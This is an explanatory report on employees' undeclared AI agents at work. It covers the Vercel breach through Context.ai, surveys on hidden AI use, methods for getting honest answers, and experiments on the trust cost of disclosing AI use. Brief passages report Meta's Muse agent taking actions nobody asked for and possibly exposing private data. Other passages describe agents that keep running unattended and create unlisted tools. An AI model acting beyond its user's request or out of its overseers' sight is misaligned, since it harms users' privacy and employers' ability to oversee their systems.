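# Getting honest disclosure of unsanctioned AI agent use inside organizations

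## What undeclared AI agents are and why employers need to know about them

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions that tools then carry out, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Employees can set one up for their own work without asking anyone. If they do not tell the people responsible for security and oversight, the employer has an undeclared agent on its systems. Employers can find out about these agents by getting staff to disclose them, perhaps with a promise of no punishment, or by searching their systems.

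A breach at Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications for other businesses, shows how one employee's sign-up for an AI product can help an attacker get into a company's systems. In June 2025 Context.ai released an office suite in which AI agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets and could also act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee appears to have signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud systems, who had probably also taken OAuth tokens, the digital keys that let one service act inside another without the user's password. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account and then internal systems, and decrypted settings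 that some customers had stored without marking them as sensitive. Such settings can include passwords and access keys. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, and neither company's statement makes clear whether Vercel's security staff knew that anyone used the product.

The same can happen on an ordinary work laptop. On September 8, 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send email, fill out forms and make purchases. Nine days later, it released a Mac version that reads local files, messages and calendars if the user allows it. Columbus (2026) pointed out in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that an employee can install it and connect it to corporate email and other business services. The employee gets a record of what the agent did and plans to do, but Columbus found no administrator's console for the employer and no way to export the record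 to security systems.

The trade press article *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that the security firm Claroc found a workplace's leave calendar on the open web because someone had asked Muse to share it. The calendar covered dozens of employees for the whole year. The address of each shared page began with the title of the conversation, and commercial services that log internet lookups had recorded those addresses. Claroc had no evidence of misuse, and Meta paused the sharing feature.

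### Unapproved and unknown

By a standard definition, shadow IT is any hardware, software or other solution that employees use inside an organization without formal approval from its IT department. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), which presents a program for finding agents on Windows laptops, adopts this definition. *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats* (Ward, 2026) describes shadow IT as "unauthorized, unregulated, and untracked". Shadow AI is the same practice with AI tools. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of Australian infrastructure operators, uses the term for unsanctioned use of advanced AI outside an organization's established controls.

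Ward's term "unauthorized" is about permission and "untracked" is about knowledge, and an employer can have one problem without the other. Unsanctioned use is the use of an AI tool or agent that the organization has not approved, whether or not a rule forbids it. An agent is undeclared if nobody has told the people responsible for oversight about it, even if the product is on the approved list. An engineer who tells the security team that she is trying out an unapproved agent is making unsanctioned use of a declared agent. If her colleague sets the company's approved assistant to go through the team's mailbox every night and tells no one, that agent is undeclared. One leader whom Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed described this pattern among staff, who were using approved technology, on data they had every right to see, in ways that nobody had assessed.

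Disclosure means that an employee tells the employer that they use an AI tool or agent, and for what. An audit is the employer's search for such use, which may involve scanning devices, reading logs, inspecting work or questioning staff who are required to answer. A compulsory questionnaire therefore counts as an audit, even though employees fill it in. An amnesty is a promise, usually for a fixed period, not to punish past unsanctioned use that an employee discloses. Conditional leniency instead gives employees who report themselves lighter treatment than those the employer catches.

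All of these are means to visibility, the share of agents in use that the organization knows about, along with their owners and access. The total number in use is hard to establish. An employer can easily count the entries in its agent register (a list of the agents in use, with each one's owner, purpose and permissions), but it can't tell from that count how many agents are missing.

### What changes when the hidden tool is an agent

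A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent treats a language model's output as an instruction, carries it out with a tool, and returns the result to the model, which produces the next instruction. Canale and Soulis set three conditions for an agent: it reaches a language model, over the internet or on the same machine; it runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions; and it has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command line, a file system or a browser. The definition applies however the software is packaged, so it covers both a commercial coding assistant and a script of a few dozen lines that an analyst wrote for herself.

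Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. A small program called an MCP server provides tools, such as mailbox search or database queries, and agents that follow the standard can call them.

When an employee uses a chatbot, the employer mostly has to worry about what the employee pastes in and what they do with the answer. The employee does both things themselves and could describe them if asked. With an agent, the employer has more to worry about, and the employee is much less likely to be present for what happens or able to describe it.

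An agent acts with its user's permissions. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026), a security guide to an agent that people host on their own machines, says the software inherits the trust of the machine and of the accounts it can use. If an employee can delete customer records, an agent with that employee's credentials can delete them too, and the log may show the employee's name either way. Canale and Soulis list among the risks a loss of accountability, when no one can tell which agent did what. Users may not know what their agent did either, in which case they cannot disclose it. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reports that after Muse took actions nobody had asked for, Meta employees raised concerns that it could be mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data.

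Agents also keep running when nobody is watching. The Muse app for the Mac stays active after the user closes its window. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work can repeat an action on a schedule or perform it when some event occurs (The Next Web, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*). OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can schedule future work for itself and restart later to continue it (VentureBeat, *OpenAI drastically updates Codex desktop app to use all other apps*). Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, described OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that keep working across connected applications while the user is away. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, so this work happens on a machine the employer does not own.

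Agents also leave behind tools that nobody approved or listed. Canale and Soulis point to the scripts, scheduled automations, software packages and MCP servers that an agent creates or installs. Some of these call a language model themselves and can produce further tools. In their simple growth model, the number of tools can increase exponentially if the organization retires them too slowly. Building one takes little skill. Columbus reports a test in which seven plain-language prompts to Muse produced a working application for tracking business deals, with data import and error checking, and the testers supplied no code. In a separate trial, Muse wrote a row of data into a live online spreadsheet in nine seconds. The spreadsheet belonged to a personal account with no corporate systems attached, so the trial doesn't show whether a company's controls would have caught the edit.

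A useful disclosure therefore has to contain different information for an agent than for a chatbot. "I use ChatGPT to draft emails" is a fair description of chatbot use and will probably stay true for months. For an agent, the employer needs to know whose permissions it has, what triggers it and what it has built, and the answers may change by next week even if the employee does nothing.

Some evidence suggests that hidden agents may be uncommon. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed leaders at 27 organizations between December 2025 and April 2026. The leaders described plenty of hidden chatbot use but no hidden agents. Their accounts deserve some weight because they were responsible for security, data and governance, but they could only report what they could see. One said that staff were building their own systems for querying internal documents, and that management heard about these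 only when the builders wanted to share them. The interviews also ended months before Muse and Dots existed.

Employers need to know about undeclared agents for fairly mundane reasons. After the breach, Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's application and urged all Google Workspace administrators to check for it, because the compromise potentially affected hundreds of users across many organizations. A company with a good register could look up the name and cut off the access, instead of having to search for the application first. Canale and Soulis note that European data protection law also requires organizations to know which outside firms receive personal data. They also cite a study of what happened to 27 shadow systems after organizations found them. Some were phased out or replaced, and others continued under the management of IT or the business unit. An employer has to find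 a system before it can make any of these choices, including the choice to keep a good tool.

### Four reasons for silence

Employees stay quiet for reasons that call for quite different responses.

Canale and Soulis describe the typical user of an undeclared agent as a well-intentioned person who installs it to get more done, does not try to hide it, and often does not know that a policy exists. In the Australian interviews, leaders similarly described staff who were unsure which tools the organization had approved, and training that focused on data handling but rarely mentioned shadow AI. Some suppliers had also switched on AI features in products that the organization already used. The remedy is to tell people about the rule, preferably when it is relevant to what they are doing. The detector that Canale and Soulis built does this with a notice that the user must acknowledge. An amnesty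 does little here, because people who do not know they have broken a rule have no reason to come forward.

Others know the rule but do not realize it applies to what they are doing. An analyst may think of a short program that calls a model and runs commands as just a script. An administrator who installs software all day may see an agent as one more installation, and a user of an approved assistant may see a new nightly automation as a setting. With these people, better questions help more than promises or threats. They can honestly answer no to "Do you use any unapproved AI?" The analyst is more likely to mention the script when asked about anything that runs on a schedule or holds a login to a company system.

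Amnesties address the fear that keeps employees from disclosing their AI agents. The gaming news site Attack of the Fanboy reported that a Meta executive told a team that installing OpenClaw on regular work laptops could cost them their jobs. An employee who already had it installed would have had good reason to remove it quietly, or to keep it and say nothing. A promise of no punishment can change that if staff believe it. But employees also fear the disclosure penalty, which is the loss of trust, credit or perceived competence that follows from saying they used AI. An employer cannot promise that a manager will think as highly of a report after learning how it was produced.

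An employee may also keep quiet about an agent because they benefit more from it if nobody knows. If it does a day's work in an hour, the employee has the rest of the day free, or gains a reputation for speed. Telling the employer may bring a higher quota, a request to teach the method to everyone else, or an order to stop. Forgiveness gives this employee no reason to disclose, because they aren't afraid of punishment. The employer would have to let them keep using the agent and keep some of the gain, as time, pay or recognition.

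One person can have several of these reasons at once, and the employer can't tell them apart because they all result in no declaration. If few people respond to an amnesty, it might be because few agents exist, because staff distrust the promise, or because most staff never thought the amnesty applied to them.

### Being told and looking

Disclosure misses agents whose owners stay silent for any of the four reasons. It also misses agents that nobody can declare, such as those created by another agent or whose owner has left the company. An audit can find some of these agents but misses others. A scan of company laptops does not detect an agent that runs entirely in a provider's cloud or on a personal phone, and it can easily miss a script that runs for a few seconds. Controls that monitor OAuth permissions miss an agent if the employee gave it an access key directly, as Columbus notes about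 Muse. Even a successful search may turn up a program and a user name without showing what the agent is for, which the owner could have explained in a sentence.

The value of combining staff declarations with a scan depends on how much they overlap. Suppose staff run 100 agents and declare 40 of them, and a scan finds 50. If 25 agents are on both lists, the employer knows about 65. If the scan finds all 40 declared agents and 10 others, the employer knows about only 50, even though each method found as many agents as before.

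The two methods also affect each other. Employees who expect a search may disclose an agent first, or they may move it somewhere the search does not reach. Several of the Australian leaders warned that heavy-handed controls push AI use onto personal devices. An employer therefore has to choose what to promise, what to search, in which order, and what to do with the people it finds. The aim is to know about the largest share of the agents in use, including those staff set up after the amnesty closes.

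## Surveys and interviews: why employees use unapproved AI and how many hide it

Several organizations have surveyed employees about unapproved AI use since late 2024. Depending on the survey, between a fifth and two-thirds of respondents use AI without approval, and between a fifth and 57% are less than open about it. Almost all the questions were about AI tools in general, so the answers mostly describe chatbots and give little idea of how many agents employees run.

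### The main surveys

The largest survey, reported in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), was by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, a consultancy that sells advice on shadow AI. HRD's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* reported a sample of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, but Melbourne Business School says the workplace findings come from the about 32,000 who had jobs.

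Most of the other surveys come from technology companies. Ivanti sells software for managing and securing company devices, Atlassian makes software for teamwork, and Okta, which published *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), sells software that controls logins and access. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) summarizes a survey that a polling firm ran for PagerDuty, whose product helps companies respond to IT failures. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* covers a survey by the computer maker Lenovo.

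| Survey | When | Who answered | Unapproved use | Hidden use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Nov 2024 to Jan 2025 | About 32,000 workers, 47 countries | 44% had used AI in ways that broke policies or guidelines | 57% were not transparent about their use or avoided revealing it |
| Ivanti | Feb 2025 | Over 6,000 office workers | 46% of AI users had tools their employer did not provide | 32% of AI users kept it secret from their employer |
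| Lenovo | Dec 2025 to Jan 2026 | 6,000 full-time staff of organizations with 1,000 or more workers, 12 countries | Between a fifth and a third used AI outside IT's oversight | No figure |
| Okta | Mar 2026 | 492 knowledge workers who had recently used AI, 7 countries | 52% had used a tool without explicit approval from IT or security | No figure |
| PagerDuty | Apr 2026 | 1,250 office workers outside IT, at companies with revenue of $500 million or more, 4 countries | 66% had used AI at work while believing that policy did not permit it | 39% would rather use AI without telling anyone |
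| Atlassian | Apr to May 2026 | 1,006 US knowledge workers | No figure | Nearly 80% were open with managers and peers, which leaves a little over 20% |

The Melbourne results, as reported in KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025), show that 44% of employees had used AI in ways that broke policies, but only 41% said their employer had a policy on generative AI. Some people may have broken broader rules, such as those on customer data, or the two percentages may be based on different groups of respondents. Breaking a policy also isn't the same as using an unapproved tool, because an employee who puts a confidential file into an approved chatbot may be breaking a policy.

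*If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of 31,000 knowledge workers, in which about 78% reported bringing their own AI tools to work. The survey was done before personal agents were on sale, and the figure doesn't measure hidden use, since an employee can bring a tool to work with the manager's full knowledge.

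### Why the totals clash

The figures disagree partly because reports use different denominators. Ivanti found that 42% of office workers used AI at work, and Help Net Security's *1 in 3 workers keep AI use a secret* specified that 32% of those users kept it secret. That is about 13% of all office workers. Fortune (2025) reported the same result as nearly one-third of workers. Janke describes PagerDuty's 66% in one place as a share of office professionals and in another as a share of workers who have used AI.

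Survey dates explain only part of the difference in results. AI use at work has grown, so findings from early 2025 are now old. But PagerDuty and Atlassian ran their surveys within a few weeks of each other in spring 2026, and one found that 39% would rather tell nobody about their AI use, while the other found that nearly 80% were open about it.

The wording probably accounts for much of that gap. PagerDuty asked people whether they would disclose their AI use or stay quiet to avoid being told it was not allowed, a situation in which being honest would mean losing the tool. Atlassian asked about general habits, namely how openly people share their AI use with managers and peers. Someone can talk about ChatGPT with her manager every week and still plan to keep quiet about a tool she expects the company to forbid. The Melbourne study's 57% is broader still, since it covers anyone who was not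 transparent about AI use or avoided revealing it. Handing in a single report without mentioning AI might be enough to count.

Workers can also use AI without approval and without hiding it from their manager. Okta asked workers whether they had ever used an AI tool "WITHOUT explicit approval from your IT or security team". Of those who had, 78% said one reason was that their team already used the tool and considered it normal, so their colleagues knew, and in many cases their manager probably did too. Such a worker could truthfully be in both Okta's 52% and Atlassian's 80%. In PagerDuty's survey, 53% of the employees who had used AI outside company policy had received informal feedback or guidance about it, and 48% had faced formal consequences such as a warning. Others at the company therefore knew about the unapproved use of at least half of these employees by the time of the survey.

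Security staff may never learn what a manager knows, however. Okta compared its 52% figure for workers with the 90% of executives who were confident in their organization's visibility into AI tools, and concluded that the confidence was misplaced. That may be right, but Okta doesn't say in describing its method whether the workers came from the executives' companies. Executives might also know about tools that nobody has approved.

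Results also depend on which countries and employers a survey covers. In Okta's survey, 67% of American workers had used unapproved AI, against 32% in Germany and 31% in France. Two surveys with identical questions could therefore differ by ten points or more because one recruited more Americans. PagerDuty's 39% rose to 47% at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion.

The sponsors also have a commercial interest in the results. Okta's report recommends Okta's product for discovering hidden agents, Janke's post recommends "proven platforms that offer governance and automation at scale", and KPMG's paper ends with a list of KPMG services. These companies gain from a high number. Atlassian, which sells software for working together openly, concludes that employers need a better culture. This doesn't mean that anyone invented data, but a sponsor chooses the questions and the headline, and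 asking whether people have ever done something produces a larger share than asking whether they do it regularly. Okta's figure drops from 52% to 24% when it counts only regular use.

An employer could reasonably estimate that perhaps a third to a half of the people who use AI at a large company have at some point used a tool without approval. A smaller group, perhaps a fifth to a third, routinely hides its AI use from the employer. Many others are generally open about using AI but selective about which details they share. These rough ranges cover AI tools of all kinds.

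### Where the 29% for unsanctioned agents comes from

One widely quoted number does concern agents. Microsoft's February 2026 post *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* reported that 29% of employees had turned to unsanctioned AI agents. The headline of Microsoft's announcement was that nearly one in three employees use unapproved agents at work. DQ India's *80% of Fortune 500 now deploying AI agents, but security lags behind* described the figure as 29% of employees "admitting" to it.

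The survey sampled data security professionals, not the general workforce. Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse*, the report behind the post, attributes the 29% figure to more than 1,700 of them, whom the research agency Hypothesis Group surveyed for Microsoft. A footnote there leads to Microsoft's *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation* (2026), which describes the sample more exactly as 1,725 senior decision-makers responsible for data security at organizations with at least 500 employees, surveyed in July and August 2025. That document contains neither the 29% figure nor the question that produced it.

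The number might be the leaders' average estimate of how many of their staff use such agents, or the share of leaders who thought at least one employee did. Either way, it reflects leaders' views of behavior that employees may be hiding from them, so it can't serve as a count of employees' own admissions. It is a sign that security leaders were worried in 2025, and 38% of them said they were concerned about staff using agents without approval or oversight.

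Surveys that do ask employees about agents may also count people who use only an AI assistant. Okta reports that 68% of knowledge workers use AI agents, but its questionnaire gave Microsoft Copilot as an example of an agent, so a person who asks Copilot to shorten an email could reasonably have answered yes. None of the published results shows how many people run software that acts on company systems without the security team's knowledge.

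### Why people use unapproved tools and why they keep quiet

Employees can have one reason for using an unapproved tool and quite another for not mentioning it. The surveys often mix them up.

Most people who use unapproved tools do so for convenience. In Okta's survey, 80% of them said it was easier to use their own accounts, 57% said getting approval was too slow or difficult, and 49% said the approved tools did not meet their needs. PagerDuty found that 89% of those who use AI on the job had first used it outside work, so they already had a tool they liked when they encountered the company's rules. Some have little choice, as 22% of AI users in Lenovo's survey said their employer provided no AI tools.

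The next reason is unclear rules. Only 43% of knowledge workers in Okta's survey thought their company's AI policy was very clear, compared with 65% of executives. Yet only 6% of those who used unapproved tools said they had not known they needed approval. These answers are compatible because an employee can know that an approval process exists without knowing which tools have passed it or whether a new feature in an old product needs approval.

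Ivanti asked people who kept their AI use secret why they did so, and EMARKETER's *AI at work* lists their answers. Respondents could evidently choose more than one.

- 36% liked having a "secret advantage"
- 30% feared that their job might be cut or reduced
- 30% thought that their boss would give them more work
- 29% worried that their skills would seem less valuable
- 27% did not want people to question their abilities
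- 24% pointed to the poor public image of AI tools
- 21% wanted to avoid IT's approval process

Only the last of these reasons is about breaking a rule, and it is the least common. If 13% of office workers hide their AI use and 21% of those do so to avoid IT, fewer than 3% of all office workers hide it for a reason that a promise of no punishment would directly address. The others who hide it are protecting an advantage, a workload, a reputation or a job. They will tell an anonymous pollster about a secret advantage because doing so doesn't put it at risk.

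PagerDuty's respondents seemed more worried about authority than Ivanti's. A third of those who use AI for work said they would hide it to avoid scrutiny from managers or leadership, 30% mentioned restrictive policies or the judgment of peers, and 29% were unsure whether their use was permitted. The two companies surveyed different people a year apart and reported different lists of reasons, so the contrast may come more from the answer options than from any change in employees. In both surveys, though, fear of formal punishment was only one of several motives.

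Lichtenberg (2026), in *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI*, reported that 78% of executives want to discipline employees for using shadow AI, while only 21% of workers say that anyone ever warned them about AI policy. The figures come from the fifth annual *State of Digital Adoption* report, for which WalkMe surveyed 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries. WalkMe is a subsidiary of the software company SAP and sells tools that help staff use other software. In the survey, 34% of workers did not know which tools their employer had approved, and 62% of executives conceded that people overstate the risk of shadow AI compared with the risk of not using AI.

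PagerDuty's numbers are hard to reconcile with this. If 66% of its respondents used AI against the rules and 48% of those faced formal consequences, then roughly a third of all respondents had received a warning or something worse, well above WalkMe's 21%. PagerDuty surveyed only large companies in four countries, which may have stricter procedures, and WalkMe's respondents may have taken "warned" to mean that someone explained the rules in advance. An employer can check its own disciplinary records, since its staff may not resemble either group.

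In PagerDuty's survey, 81% of respondents thought their company applied AI rules differently to leadership than to everyone else. Employees who believe this may also expect the company to reinterpret a promise of amnesty once they have come forward.

### What interviews add

Surveys offer people a list of reasons. Interviewers speak to far fewer people but can discover reasons that nobody thought to list.

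Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed 41 freelancers and then surveyed another 100 freelancers and 145 clients. Of the 41 interviewed, 16 said they would disclose AI use only if the client asked. Five routinely volunteered it, and three avoided disclosing it at all. The others decided case by case or disclosed it with reassurances, for example that they had used AI only to proofread.

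Most of the freelancers who didn't tell clients about their AI use kept quiet because they thought AI was so common that mentioning it would be odd, not because they feared the client's reaction. One compared it to discussing with a boss which email software you use. Nearly two-thirds also believed that clients could usually tell from the work, and took a client's silence for consent. Clients were much less sure, rating their confidence in recognizing AI-assisted work at an average of 3.1 on a five-point scale.

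Clients and freelancers each waited for the other to bring up AI use. About a quarter of clients (25.9%) expected freelancers to disclose it without prompting, but only 8.6% of freelancers said they would. This suggests that asking is an easy first step for employers. People who disclose "only if asked" were the largest group in the interviews, and they don't need an amnesty.

The wording of a client's AI rules strongly affected what freelancers said they would do. Hwang and colleagues showed 100 freelancers real client policies and asked how they would behave under each. The more a policy encouraged AI, the more willing they were to disclose using it, often beyond what the client wanted. Clients expected freelancers who broke a ban to say so, but freelancers tended to see a ban as a reason to stay silent, because disclosure would only confirm misconduct. The survey measured intentions rather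 than behavior, and freelancers, unlike employees, have no IT department and can move on to another client. Still, an employee who discloses breaking a strict ban also confirms misconduct, and has more to lose.

Xia and colleagues interviewed 19 office workers between December 2024 and January 2025, in jobs from accounting to astrophysics. Several saw the ability to remove the signs of AI from their work as proof of professional skill. On this view, it takes an expert to see what is wrong with a chatbot's answer and rewrite it until nobody can tell. Pride can therefore keep people as quiet about their AI use as fear does, and a manager who looks for clumsy, obviously generated text will find only the beginners. Xia and colleagues excluded anyone whose employer prohibited generative AI, so their interviews can't show how common fear of discipline is.

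Employees also disclose to some people and not others. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), some respondents would tell colleagues but not clients. One was proud of AI-assisted work but still felt a need to be careful about saying so because of the stigma. A lecturer would not share a failed AI experiment with colleagues who were "in love with AI". With a question such as "Are you open about your AI use?", these people have to give one answer for every audience, so an employer would learn more by asking who knows about a particular tool.

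### How far self-reports undercount

A person who hides AI use from an employer may also hide it from a survey, and the employer's own questionnaire can make honest answers harder to give. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of eleven teams in a software organization, used a form that asked about the company's AI policy. The form offered the answer "Yes, and follows it" but had no option for someone who knew the policy and did not follow it. The interviewer was a member of staff, and the study had no independent record of behavior to compare with the answers.

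Social desirability bias is the tendency to give survey answers that make the respondent look good. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) divides its causes into three types: people fear material penalties, such as a fine or dismissal; they worry about what others will think of them; and they may not want to admit something even to themselves.

The bias can be large. Bursztyn and colleagues collected studies that compared each person's answer with a record of what that person had done. In a study of businesses in Uganda, 85% of those that had evaded tax denied it. In some studies of tax evasion, benefit fraud and cheating, direct questions uncovered less than half of the true total. By contrast, Norwegians' answers about whether they had voted matched the official register 96% of the time. The bias for unapproved AI use probably falls between the two, since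 most people consider it less shameful than fraud but might still lose a job over it. None of the workplace surveys above compared answers with records, so the size of the bias in their totals is unknown.

#### Asking about other people

Students have been the main subjects of research on underreported AI use. For *Underreporting of AI use*, presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas surveyed 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own use of AI and then about their peers' use. People who are ashamed to admit something about themselves may report it freely about others. About 60% said they used AI themselves, while the figure for peers was about 90%.

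Imas explained in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025) why he believes the true figure is closer to 90%. The researchers showed the gap to a second group and asked what caused it, and most of the answers were that students don't want to admit using AI. According to The Hechinger Report, this group was made up of 98 undergraduates, and some said that admitting it would make a student look lazy or unable to do the coursework alone. Imas had also seen ChatGPT open on the laptops when he walked through his own classroom. But he acknowledged that nobody can be sure without a record of what students do on their computers.

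The researchers themselves raised a serious alternative explanation, which is that people may overestimate their peers' AI use. The Hechinger Report points out that students commonly believe their classmates drink more and take more drugs than they really do. AI is a visible topic on campus, and a few enthusiastic users can make its use look universal. The second group's explanations don't rule this out, because those students were also guessing about other people.

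The 60% and 90% figures could also differ without anyone lying or misjudging their peers. According to The Hechinger Report, 90% of the students believed that *the average student* used AI, which is true if 60% of students use it. The results on frequency are harder to explain this way. Students most often put their own use at zero or one day a week, but the median answer for others was four or five days. Either they understate their own use or they overstate their peers' use, and the survey can't show which.

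In an office, the same question would work best within a small team whose members see one another's screens. Bursztyn and colleagues note that people describe their social circle more accurately when its members are similar and the respondent knows them well. Asking "How many of the six people on your team have an agent that runs without them?" is better than asking about "employees here".

#### Hiding one answer among many

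Other methods hide individual answers. In a list experiment, the researcher gives one group a list of harmless statements and asks only how many apply. A second group gets the same list plus the sensitive statement. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.3, about half of the second group must have counted the sensitive statement, but the researcher can't tell which people did. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, ran a list experiment with undergraduates in Vietnam and concluded that students conceal cheating with AI when asked directly.

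An indirect method still misses people who do not know they have done anything wrong. Igor Chirikov and colleagues used one with more than 95,000 students at 20 American research universities in spring 2024, and found that at least 9% of those who used AI had cheated with it. Chirikov said in a University of California interview that the estimate was conservative, partly because students had to recognize that their use was not allowed. An employer's survey would likewise miss the analyst who thinks of her agent as "just a script".

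Randomized response adds chance to the answers. Suppose an employer asks 1,000 employees, "Do you run an AI agent that is not on the company's register?" Each person first tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails say "yes" whatever the truth is. Suppose 650 people say yes. About 500 people got tails, so about 500 of the yeses came from the coin. The other 150 came from the 500 or so who answered truthfully, and 150 out of 500 is 30%. If *p* is the true share, the calculation is:

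0.65 = 0.5 + 0.5 × *p*, so *p* = 0.30

The employer now estimates that about 300 employees have unlisted agents but doesn't know who they are. This estimate is useful just before an amnesty because, if 40 people come forward during it, the employer knows that most have not.

The method depends on people following the coin toss. If 50 of the 500 employees who got tails refuse to say "yes" because it feels like a false confession, the number of yeses falls to 600 and the estimate falls from 30% to 20%. The method also gives only partial cover. Even if everyone follows the coin toss, someone who says yes has a 46% chance of running an unlisted agent (0.30 divided by 0.65), compared with 30% for an employee picked at random. A "no" clears the person entirely, so a cautious agent user still has a reason to say it. The estimate is also less precise because half the answers reveal nothing about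 agent use. With 200 employees instead of 1,000, the margin of error at the 95% level is about 13 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 43%. A direct question would need less than a quarter as many people for the same precision, provided they told the truth.

Bursztyn and colleagues are fairly discouraging about how well indirect questioning works in practice. Randomized response raises the number of people who admit to stigmatized behavior, by 11 percentage points on average in one meta-analysis, but the increase may not make the estimate more accurate, because confused respondents also say yes by mistake. When researchers compared the estimates with known facts, they were often inaccurate, and some were even below zero. In one set of experiments, over 79% of participants said they understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the method to protect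 them fully. An elaborate privacy procedure can also alarm people by making the question seem dangerous. List experiments have similar problems. Among the Ugandan businesses, the list method raised the rate of false reports of tax evasion from 5% to about 18%.

The right method depends on what employees want to protect. If they fear discipline, they need real anonymity, which an outside firm can promise more believably than the security department can. If they are embarrassed in front of colleagues, a private online form may be enough. Secrecy doesn't help employees who don't want to see themselves as needing AI to do their jobs, so it is better to ask them about other people. Wording that makes the behavior sound normal, such as "Many people here have tried tools that aren't on the approved list", takes almost no effort to add, although the evidence that it works is mixed.

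### When employees have reason to exaggerate

All of this assumes that employees want to hide their AI use. Many employers now want their staff to use AI, and there the bias can reverse. Imas gave the example of an employee who is encouraged to use AI but doesn't know how, or objects to its environmental impact, and so would overstate their own use. A researcher who asked such employees about themselves and their colleagues would expect them to claim more use for themselves than for others.

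Surveys can also overstate openness. Some of the nearly 80% in Atlassian's survey who described themselves as open may have given the answer they thought a modern workplace expects, even though Atlassian's experiment found that colleagues think less of people who disclose AI use. The survey was double-blind, which should reduce this effect, but people promised anonymity can still give answers that fit how they like to see themselves.

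Employees can overstate and understate their AI use in the same questionnaire. An employee whose bonus depends on adopting AI may inflate the hours he spends with the approved assistant and leave out the agent he runs on his own account. An employer that adds up the answers to a general question about AI may believe its workforce is unusually candid. It would do better to ask separately about approved tools, unapproved tools and anything that runs without supervision, and to keep the answers from whoever decides on bonuses.

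## Experiments on what disclosure costs the person who discloses

Employees who hide their AI use for fear of what others will think are often right to worry. Researchers have shown people the same piece of work with and without a statement that its author used AI, and in most of these experiments people judged the author more harshly when they saw the statement. The size of the difference depends on who is judging, what they are judging and how much they use AI themselves.

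### Lost trust

In 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona published the broadest set of experiments. In each of the 13 experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants in total, people placed less trust in someone who disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three of the results. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less if the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less if the designers disclosed it.

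Schilke and Reimann also tested gentler statements, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output, but trust still fell. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, respondents who were cautiously open to disclosure wanted to do something similar. They preferred to describe how they had used the AI because they feared that a bare label would make others think they had done no work. A fuller account may be fairer to the employee, but it doesn't seem to prevent the loss of trust.

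Trust dropped furthest when a third party revealed the AI use, for example after running the work through an AI detector. Because it dropped less when people disclosed their own use, Schilke and Reimann suggested in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that being upfront may be the better policy.

Whether that is good advice for a particular employee depends on the likelihood of exposure, because employees who disclose are certain to lose some trust but lose more if they stay silent and somebody finds out. An employee whose agent runs on a personal account that nobody checks could reasonably expect to lose less trust by staying silent. Schilke and Reimann apply the same logic to compulsory disclosure. They think the threat of exposure can make people comply if the organization enforces the policy strictly.

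*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, examines why trust falls. They first analyzed written interviews to see what people objected to, then tested their explanation in an experiment with short fictional scenarios and repeated it. Disclosure worsened three judgments. People saw the work as less typical of how it is normally done. They saw the person as less committed to the job, because a machine seemed to have taken over some of the effort and responsibility. They also saw less authenticity, since the result might not reflect the person's own judgment. A human resources manager who says she shortlisted candidates with ChatGPT could raise all three doubts, even if the shortlist is excellent.

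The doubt about whether AI use is typical should weaken as more people use AI. The doubts about effort and judgment could last longer, and they may be stronger for agents, which do more of the work unattended.

### Lower ratings for competence and effort

In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) measured how competent an engineer seems to colleagues, which is closer than trust to what a performance review covers. They had 1,026 engineers at a large Chinese technology company review identical Python code. The researchers varied whether the description said that the code's author had used AI, and whether the author was a man or a woman.

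According to Dataconomy's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025), reviewers who thought the author had used AI rated the author's competence at 6.18 on average on an 11-point scale, 9% below the 6.80 average from reviewers who thought the author had worked unaided. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = −0.31). If ratings follow a bell curve, about 62% of reviewers in the unaided group gave a higher score than the average reviewer in the AI group. The effect on a single review is modest, but it could matter for someone whose colleagues review her code every week.

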